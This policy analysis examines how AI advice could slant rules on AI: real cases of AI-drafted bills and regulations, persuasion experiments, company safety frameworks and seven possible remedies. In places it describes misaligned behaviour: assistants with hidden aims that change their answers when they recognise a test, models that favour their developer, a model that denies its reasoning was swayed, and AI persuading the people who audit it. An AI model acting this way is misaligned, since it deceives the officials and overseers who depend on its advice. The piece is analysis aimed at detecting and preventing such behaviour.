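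The expert scores would be the hardest part. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared models' answers with expert consensus on policies such as the minimum wage and universal healthcare, but experts on AI policy agree much less, and many of them work for AI companies or campaign against them. Officials' opinions could serve as a second comparison. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), 64 percent of local policymakers agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16 percent disagreed, but this measures what officials want, not whether they are right. It would help to include some questions with known answers, such as how much companies had spent complying with an existing rule.

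The experiment would also have to be large. If a model's answers typically vary by about one point, detecting a tilt of 0.14, the size of OpenAI's favouritism in the earlier study, would take roughly 800 answers per industry from each model, even if the expert scores were exact.

A few variations would help separate the causes. Changing the official's stated opinion would measure sycophancy, and changing which company the rule affected would measure loyalty to the developer. Telling the model that specialists would check its work would test the earlier prediction about hidden aims. The result could also be no tilt, or a tilt towards rules that are too strict. In the earlier model of correction, b, the tilt in the advice, would then be zero or negative.

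### Error, misalignment or the developer's responsibility

Betley and colleagues call covert value leakage a form of misalignment because it goes against what users want and is likely to mislead them. This seems right for the giraffe example. The estimate of the number of spots changed when the consequences changed, although the actual number had not, and the reasoning included a denial that the consequences had affected the estimate.

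It is less convincing for the salaries. Nothing in the prompt gave a model a reason to favor a high figure, and the models may have learned from too many articles about very high pay in AI. That would be an ordinary error, even though it consistently goes in one direction. Whether it also counts as misalignment depends on how strictly one defines "aligned".

One could apply the same distinction to the assistant in case C by asking it twice what outside testing would cost, first with no context and then after telling it that a high figure would lead to a weaker rule. If the estimate rises the second time, the assistant is probably favouring an outcome. If both estimates are equally inflated, it is more likely mistaken about testing.

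An ordinary error may be no safer than partiality to the developer. Officials could discover an assistant's partiality by asking another company's model, since there is no reason to expect that model to favor the same developer. A second model would have been little help with the salaries, because it would probably have made the same mistake.

Developers are responsible for either kind of tilt to the extent that they could have found and fixed it. Four companies now have public evidence that their models favour the company that made them, and Finke and Casper have invited them to investigate and report the cause. A company that does nothing will gradually come to resemble the company in the earlier mixed case, which noticed a convenient slant and left it alone. Buyl and colleagues doubt that regulators could enforce neutrality. According to Discover Magazine's *AI systems reflect the ideology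 of their creators, say scientists*, they suggest requiring companies to disclose the design choices that affect a model's leanings.

Responsibility is harder to assign when every developer's models share an error. Each company could reasonably say that its assistant was no worse than the others, and a regulator comparing the assistants would find that their answers agreed. If such an error turned out to affect advice on AI rules, it would be the best real example of case C.

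## How far AI already reaches law-making, and how well it persuades

A shared error in AI advice can affect a rule only if the people writing the rule use that advice. Many of them now use AI, though mostly on rules unrelated to AI. In the earlier model of correction, this evidence helps estimate w (how heavily officials rely on AI) but not b (the tilt in the advice).

### Bills in the US House

The lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. In 2026 Politico interviewed eight current and former officials and reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, an anonymous person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills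 from scratch. This is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have timed the work.

The errors are often small. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another source gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Definitions would matter just as much in a law on AI. If "developer" meant only a company that trains a model from scratch, the law would not cover companies that modify somebody else's model.

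Politico also cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, but this figure covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when the office received 5,623 requests, compared with 3,271 in the same period of the previous one. Over the first 13 months, requests rose 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Excluding the first 60 days, the office received about 6 percent fewer requests than in the same months of the previous Congress (17,616 compared with 18,708). The counts therefore show little sign that AI has multiplied requests. Each request might still take longer, and Warren Burke, who now heads the office, wrote in March that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

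Legislative staff use AI to plan hearings as well as to draft text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee also used AI for ideas about which witnesses to call to a hearing and what to ask them. Suggesting witnesses could affect a law more than drafting an amendment does, because the choice of witnesses influences which arguments members hear, and no lawyer checks the list for errors.

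Other accounts describe Congress as slow to adopt AI. In Roll Call (2026), an advocate for more use of AI in Congress describes "slow adoption" rather than refusal. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told House appropriators that in every training session staff say they feel behind and don't know what the rules permit. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress was still asking for $5.4 million to build an AI platform that would, among other things, help its researchers prepare briefings for lawmakers.

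These accounts are compatible if individual staffers have adopted AI faster than the institution has. That would also make AI use hard to measure, and one staffer told Politico that people who use AI for this work tend not to talk about it. Politico reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be written entirely by AI, but a chatbot could still have written part of one, such as a crucial definition.

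### Agencies and state governments

Some executive agencies have gone further than Congress and made AI drafting official policy. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, describes a US Department of Transportation plan to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a still unpublished aviation rule.

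A member of the department's staff recalled a demonstration for employees at which the presenter called most of the text in the preambles of its rules "word salad" that Gemini could produce. But under US law, an agency gives its reasons for a rule in the preamble, and a court can strike down the rule if those reasons are bad. If Gemini writes the reasons after officials have chosen the rule, its influence is probably small. It would have more influence if busy officials read its reasons first and then chose a rule to match.

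None of this concerns AI regulation yet, but it easily could. The same department regulates self-driving cars and plans a rule on how to assess their safety. If it used Gemini for that rule, a Google model would be helping to write rules for Waymo, which runs a fleet of self-driving cars and is owned by Google's parent company. There is no report that this has happened, and Google's models showed no favouritism towards Google in the experiment by Finke and Casper.

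Governments also use AI to decide which existing rules to cut. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use a tool from Vulcan Technologies, a startup founded that year, as part of an effort to reduce regulation by a third. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that the tool scans regulations and guidance for text that agencies could streamline. At the federal level, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to have a language model help rescind half of all federal regulations. In both cases people decided to cut regulation, and by how much, before any AI reviewed the rules. The AI can still influence which rules are cut, and an official reviewing thousands of pages may not question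 its list.

The clearest account of AI affecting the content of a bill comes from Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator whom McQue interviewed. Priestley had used language models to compare how states protect the personal data they hold, and the comparison drew her attention to one approach. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's law. A different comparison might have led her to write a different bill, although the AI didn't argue for any approach and several people reviewed the idea afterwards.

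Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may make new laws more like old ones. This could be a particular problem for AI regulation, since there are few AI laws to copy. If most AI assistants suggested the same early statute as a template, legislators who used it would copy its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Ministers who use chatbots

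Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks for two or three more, thinks about the answer and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots at all in his capacity as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts his chatbot use as private thinking, but a minister's private thinking presumably affects what he does in office.

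German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He did not say whether any of that wording stayed in the bill.

In Britain, the government's in-house assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Copilot for free. The Ministry of Justice has also arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. These figures show that the tools are common in government, but they don't distinguish a civil servant who shortens an email from one who asks which policy to adopt.

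### Cases that concern AI policy

In 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI. ChatGPT wrote the text, and Lieu called it the first piece of federal legislation written by AI. It is a poor example of AI influence, though, because Lieu chose the position himself and the resolution regulated nobody.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had less of a position in mind when he asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. New Scientist obtained this question and six others through a freedom of information request. The answer might well have influenced how he thought about AI policy. The wording could also have influenced the answer, since the question presupposed that adoption was too slow and was only about the causes. But nobody has traced a policy to the exchange,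 which was about promoting AI rather than restricting it. The government rejected later requests for wider lists of prompts as "vexatious", so there are few others to compare this one with.

Companies also write AI legislation. Anthropic was circulating its own draft federal bill in October 2026, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), but nothing in the report suggests that Claude wrote it.

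The best example of AI output changing the course of an AI policy comes from South Africa. The cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then found that some of the academic articles cited in the draft did not exist. iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found* gives the number as at least six of 67 academic citations, about 9 percent, while DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says at least 10 percent. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). In a statement quoted by MyJoyOnline, he called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". His department later blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two officials, according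 to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026).

It is less certain how much of the policy AI wrote. DLA Piper thought the false references suggested that AI had generated the draft itself. However, South Africa's home affairs department found apparently invented sources in an immigration paper the same week, and its initial review suggested that somebody had added the reference list after the text was finished. The same could have happened with the AI policy. Fasken (2026), another law firm, expected the policy's direction to stay much the same because the draft followed a 2024 government framework.

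The main effect so far has been delay. Malatsi withdrew the draft in the government's official gazette of 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026), and an independent panel is rebuilding it. allAfrica's *South Africa Delays AI Policy After Fake References Scandal* gave January 2027 as the date for a new version. By September, Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) reported that the minister had promised one by March. South Africans will therefore get to comment on a new draft nine to eleven months after they first saw the old one.

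This counts as AI influence on AI governance in the broad sense, but it is not evidence that AI weakened a law on AI. The document was a draft policy, and the new panel may well write a better one. A delay could do harm if companies released something dangerous that the policy would have stopped, but nobody has identified such a case.

South Africa is also a fairly encouraging example of correction, because journalists found the false references within about two weeks of publication. Malatsi told parliament that his department had not detected them before then, and the cabinet evidently missed them too. But anyone can check whether an article exists by searching for it. An inflated estimate of the cost of outside testing, supported by real articles, would have been much harder to notice. The known cases of AI influence will therefore tend to be the clumsiest ones, so they don't show that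 AI influence is usually clumsy.

### Experiments on persuasion

In much of this use, an official asks AI for help. AI can also try to change someone's mind, and the best evidence on how well it does this comes from experiments at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

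The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them (95 percent interval) |
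|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

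AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling when a persuader had made things up.

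In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The donations are only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving away 21 pence costs the donor very little and many people are glad to have given to charity.

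Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The donation experiment had no measurable effect on a new decision to give.

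### Officials who hear the other side

These participants heard one side of an issue from a stranger, whereas an official deciding on a testing rule will get opposing advice from companies and campaigners, and her colleagues may have worked on the subject for years. If an AI system argued to her against outside testing, an elite debater argued for it, and the two effects simply added up, the AI's side would come out ahead by less than five points on a 100-point scale. If both sides used AI, the effects might cancel out. The experiments did not test either situation, and one side might do better than this arithmetic suggests by speaking first.

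Expertise should also help people resist AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The better-informed participants were still members of the public. A specialist in AI testing might be much harder to persuade than they were, but a minister busy with other decisions might not be.

The explanation based on volume also makes the results less worrying for written policy advice. Human lobbyists were at a disadvantage in live chat because they could not type fast enough. With three weeks to prepare a submission, they can include as many facts as they like, so AI's lead would probably shrink. AI might still let a small group write as much as a large company, or let the large company write to every committee member individually.

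Fading would limit AI's influence on officials less than its influence on voters, because an official can sign a rule an hour after reading the advice, while a voter who hears an argument in May may forget it by a November election. Most major rules take longer and involve many people, which gives the effect time to wear off. But people who consult a chatbot every day, as Wildberger does, may keep renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

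The experiments also differ from an ordinary government office because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, using a strategy that earlier work had found most effective. An assistant with an accidental slant, like the one in case C, has no such instruction and might move people much less, although its user would not be expecting an argument and so might be less guarded. The results apply most directly to case B, where a developer wants a particular outcome and could train its assistant to argue for it.

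Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies that supply persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For instance, an AI company could let its models argue both sides of every issue except its own regulation, though this example is an inference from their point. They also suggest that misaligned systems could persuade the people who audit them, which is closer to case A. They tested neither possibility in their experiments.

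### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

An AI system can also influence governance indirectly, by producing evidence that officials later use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

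Claude was therefore helping to measure how much work Claude does. The figure could still be right, but a rating error could matter if a rule depended on that figure. Suppose a law required an outside review once AI led half of a company's research. If the true share was 52 percent and the rater mistook one in ten AI-led projects for human-led ones, the company would report 47 percent and the review would not happen.

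The error could go in either direction. Betley and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent was biased towards Claude's work, and a rater with the same bias might give Claude too much credit. A model disposed to avoid scrutiny would give it too little. Anthropic also has reasons to prefer either a high figure, which may impress investors, or a low one, which may reassure regulators.

The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level, because a rater that missed half of the AI-led work in both months would still have recorded a steep increase. But a change of rater between the two months, or a change in what counts as "leading", could produce a false trend. People outside the company could check the level fairly easily by re-rating a random sample, if they had access to the records and could tell who had led each project. A sample of 400 projects would give a margin of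 error of about 4 percentage points either way.

The second condition may become harder to meet. As Claude takes on more of the work, fewer people will know firsthand how a project developed, and Claude will have written more of the records they rely on. The same problem would be more serious for safety tests. If a model chose the method, ran the test and graded the result, the report would give a regulator no evidence independent of the model. Anthropic's figure covers research and development in general, so it does not measure how close safety testing is to that point.

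### From reach to direction

To find out whether AI has pushed any of these rules in a particular direction, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers, the successive drafts and an independent view of what the rule should have been. Governments have released very little of this material. South Africa's home affairs department may be a useful exception, because it has appointed a law firm to review every policy document it has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review could reveal how often officials relied on AI without saying so. But if the lawyers look only for invented sources, they will miss advice that was accurate but one-sided.

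So far there is no proven case of AI advice weakening a law on AI, let alone one that led to a disaster. Most of the officials in these examples could stop using AI tomorrow and would only work more slowly, so their reliance is not yet hard to reverse.

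## Whether the classification changes what should be done

Officials can take precautions against slanted advice before any case is proven, but someone has to be responsible for taking them. Supporters of a separate category argue that nobody currently is. A company's alignment researchers look for hidden aims, its misuse team looks for harmful customers, and the regulator assumes that the company has checked its product. All of them could miss an assistant with an accidental slant, as in case C. Opponents think a new category would split a small field and duplicate existing work on alignment and misuse.

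### What happened when OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, is a small real test of whether categories matter. If OpenAI "tracks" a capability, it measures it before major releases and does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has adequate safeguards. For a "research category", OpenAI promises only to work on threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

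In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and did not make it a research category either. The company argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what would replace the category: the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

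Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. That approach is a problem if the regulators are the people being persuaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company is still responsible even if society also needs to respond.

The category partly returned a year later. In May 2026, OpenAI released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements, CIO Dive reported. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks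 monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Both sides can use this episode. Removing the category meant that OpenAI no longer had to measure persuasion before a release, so the classification had a practical effect. But the category was restored without a threshold. A new entry for AI influence on AI governance could likewise describe the risk without requiring any test for it.

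### Case C under the companies' frameworks

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Case C is plausible, but it fits the other criteria less well. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and case C could cause that much harm only through some other model. "Measurable" refers to tests of capability, but a slant is not a capability, and a model could become much more capable while its slant stayed the same.

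An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have brought it about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Regulators were adopting weak rules long before then. The last criterion requires harm that is immediate or has no feasible remedy, but a later regulator can usually repeal a rule. Case C would meet this criterion only if officials had lost the ability to correct their mistakes, as in the pessimistic version of the earlier correction model.

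These criteria seem reasonable for a policy that can stop a release, since it would be excessive to hold back a model because its cost estimates were 20 percent too high. But they exclude slow, indirect harms, which somebody else must then address. OpenAI also designs its safeguards around two sources of harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model. Case A fits the second. Case B fits neither if OpenAI itself wants the slant, and case C has no malicious user and, in the narrow sense, no misaligned model.

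The framework also has a gap that could matter for government assistants. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained in Fortune that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning an assistant on a ministry's old policy papers could give it a slant without making it more capable.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stricter isolation of models during training, more monitoring, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. Some of the monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning for signs such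 as a stated intention to cheat. This could expose the assistant in case A, but the assistant in case C has no such intention.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework treats this as misuse, so the threshold covers outsiders who might use a model to mislead a regulator. Google DeepMind considers controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for misuse by insiders. Those could stop a rogue employee, but not a company that had chosen the slant as policy. Case A would come under a separate threshold for models stealthy enough to undermine human control, and Case C does not fit any of the framework's thresholds.

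Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for highly manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning makes sense for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but it is weaker when the people being manipulated are regulators, because regulation is one of society's defences.

The company's experiments come somewhat closer to case C. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests with human participants that measured how readily a model attempts manipulation and how well it works. In one condition, the researchers did not explicitly steer the model. Such a test could reveal whether a model tends to push officials in one direction without being instructed to, though an honest mistake about costs would not count as manipulation.

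### The EU code and guidance for officials

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, developers who follow it must always assess four risks, the same four that OpenAI lists. The code's definition of harmful manipulation, quoted by European Partnership for Democracy (2025), includes the strategic distortion of beliefs by targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", which would presumably include the head of a regulator. OpenAI's version mentions elections, public opinion and democratic processes, but not decision-makers.

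Case B fits the code's definition well. Case A could fall under manipulation or loss of control. Case C is neither strategic nor targeted, so it could only fall under the code's more general requirement to look for other systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, notes that these include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, with harm to democratic processes as one example. A developer could therefore write a scenario in which officials in many countries receive the same slanted advice.

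However, nothing in the code directs a developer to that scenario. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary under the code, lists only the four standard risks. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the code to name concrete threats to democracy, but its examples include vote suppression and election disinformation but not advice to regulators. In addition, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models, not to AI systems. A developer following it cannot control whether six overworked people edit a draft lightly.

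Guidance for officials could deal with that part of the problem. But AlgorithmWatch found that government documents in Germany, Switzerland and the UK often call for "human oversight" of chatbots without explaining how this would prevent slanted answers. The staff in case C did oversee their assistant, in that they read and edited its draft.

Some advice to officials may make things worse. AlgorithmWatch reports that officials are sometimes advised to tell a chatbot which minister they are briefing, the kind of detail that swayed some answers in its tests. It thinks officials need more than fact-checking, such as discussion with colleagues and reflection on how they wrote the prompt. That is hard to do if the office adopted the chatbot to save time. AlgorithmWatch is writing its own guidance, which may help somewhat.

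None of these documents would reliably catch case C. The EU code comes closest, but only if a developer thinks to include it.

### Seven remedies

**Training and testing for honesty** is already part of alignment work. In October 2026 OpenAI made honesty and transparency one of five core values in its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the spec, models should be open about what they know and do not know, though OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Honesty would prevent much of case A if the assistant stayed honest when it thought nobody was checking. It would do little about case B, because the developer controls the training and an assistant can promote self-testing using only true statements. The assistant in case C is already sincere. Honesty training might teach it to give a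 range for the cost of outside testing, but the range would still be too high if its sources were one-sided.

**Tests of advice on AI policy** would check for the slant directly. The matched questions on AI and medical devices proposed earlier would work best in case C, because there the assistant has no reason to behave differently during a test. In case A, the assistant might recognise the test and change its answers. In case B, the developer could train the assistant to pass any questions the developer had seen, so outsiders would have to write the questions and keep some secret. Several governments could share the cost of the expert panel that the comparison needs.

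**Disclosing and logging** how officials use AI would help investigators trace a recommendation's source. With the original prompt, they could put the same question to another model, or change the minister's name and ask again, to see whether the answer changed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend decision records for AI in government. They also point out that a newspaper's competitors can see and criticise its slant, whereas conversations with AI are private. However, logs would prevent a bad rule only if someone read them in time. Officials who disliked being logged might also use chatbots on their own phones. Publishing the logs only after the decision might reduce that temptation, but would delay any correction.

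**Lobbying disclosure that covers AI-made submissions** applies to a different channel of influence from the one in case B. If one model wrote 1,200 of the regulator's 3,000 consultation responses, the staff would want to know, because those responses could share a slant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that officials often treat a fluent, well-organised letter as a sign that its writer cares about the issue, and AI makes that sign unreliable even when the letter is sincere. But the developer in case B sold the regulator a product and submitted nothing. The disclosure rule would cover the developer only if the law treated deliberately slanted advice from a product as lobbying, which seems defensible but would be hard to enforce.

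Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend **using systems from several developers**. This would probably expose the slant in cases A and B, because there is no obvious reason for a rival's model to share it. It is less useful in case C, because models can share an error, as they did on salaries for AI jobs. Suppose outside testing would cost 10 million a year, and three assistants estimate 12, 13 and 14 million. The average is 13 million, and the close agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

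**Evidence from outside auditors** would reduce regulators' dependence on the companies and their models. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers, and California AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with the state. Auditors could help in all three cases, provided they didn't use the same assistant for the audit. In the regulator's case, though, the assistant advised against outside testing, so the audits would need a legal basis that the weak rule could not remove.

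Scheduled human review would limit how long a bad rule lasted. If the regulator reviewed its testing rule after two years, and the developers it covers released four major models a year between them, up to eight models would be released under the weaker rule before the review. Reviewers would also have to start from the original evidence, not the assistant's paper. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model moved towards its opinion. Staff who worked on the first draft may therefore be poor judges of it, even if they review it without AI.

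The entries in the table are inferences from the details of the three cases.

| Remedy | Case A: hidden aim | Case B: developer's design | Case C: accidental slant | Who works on it or proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing for honesty | Yes, if it holds outside tests | No | Partly | AI companies |
| Tests of advice on AI policy | Partly | Yes, if outsiders run them | Yes | No regular owner, though researchers run similar tests |
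| Disclosure and logging of AI use | Partly, after the fact | Partly, after the fact | Partly, after the fact | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| Lobbying disclosure for AI-made submissions | No | Only if the law counts a product's advice | Only for slanted submissions | Wei and colleagues, for transparency in general |
| Systems from several developers | Yes, unless they share the aim | Yes | Only if their slants differ | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
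| Evidence from outside auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they work independently of the assistant | State legislators |
| Scheduled human review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Legislatures, through ordinary review clauses |

### Separate attention without a separate catastrophe

Most of these remedies already have some support, which favours the opponents of a new category. Several also help with more than one case. A regulator can ask for a second opinion without knowing whether its assistant is scheming or mistaken. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of industry. They proposed this to counter regulatory capture, but people who can make their own estimates of the cost of testing would be useful in all three cases.

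Testing advice on AI policy is the exception. It is the most direct remedy for case C, but it does not appear in either company's framework, among the four risks in the EU code, or in the official guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed. This supports the claim that nobody is responsible for the problem. But a missing remedy is weaker evidence for a separate category than a separate cause would be, because people may have overlooked an ordinary problem or judged it minor. One-sided sources and overworked staff still cause case C, and neither is unique to AI governance.

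The missing test does not need a separate team, either. The same matched questions could reveal a hidden aim, a commercial slant or an accident, so researchers who already test models for misalignment or bias could add them to their existing work. OpenAI says it studies bias in its products outside the *Preparedness Framework*, and the questions would fit into that work. A separate group would probably build much the same test, then need help from the teams it had split from to find out which of the three causes it had detected.

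Opponents can also argue that rules for government use of AI would fill the gap. A government could refuse to use an assistant for AI policy work until outsiders had tested its advice on that subject. It could also apply a conflict-of-interest rule and keep an assistant away from the options paper if the proposed rule would cover the company that made it, just as an official who owns shares in a company often has to stay out of decisions about it. Since most of the best models come from such companies, a complete ban might leave the staff with no good assistant. It would be easier to have people write the cost estimate and the recommendation, and let AI sort the responses.

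This is a strong reply, because a government could adopt such rules without agreeing on what counts as misalignment or proving that anyone had bad intentions. It is partly circular, because rules on officials' use of AI are also AI governance, and the staff might ask their AI assistant to draft them. But writing these rules is a much smaller task than regulating an industry, and a few people could do it without AI.

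A bigger limitation is that government rules would not cover companies' own policies, which are also part of AI governance. If OpenAI's staff asked a model to help them rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, an accidental slant in its advice could affect the thresholds for later models. No one has reported this happening. Anthropic's sabotage reports offer little reassurance here because they rely heavily on the model's lack of a consistent goal, and a model without one could still accidentally give slanted advice.

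OpenAI and Google DeepMind could include AI influence on AI governance in their frameworks without calling it a separate route to catastrophe, since both frameworks already contain entries for risk factors. OpenAI's research categories can include capabilities that pose no direct risk but could undermine safeguards against other risks. Google DeepMind tracks the automation of AI research partly because it could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Slanted advice from AI systems on AI rules could have a similar effect.

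Such an entry would need a test, someone responsible for running it, and a result that would require the company to act. If the slant were accidental, the company might have to warn government customers and correct the model by a fixed date, which would be more proportionate than delaying its release. Without those requirements, the entry would probably have as little effect as the one for harmful manipulation in OpenAI's current list.
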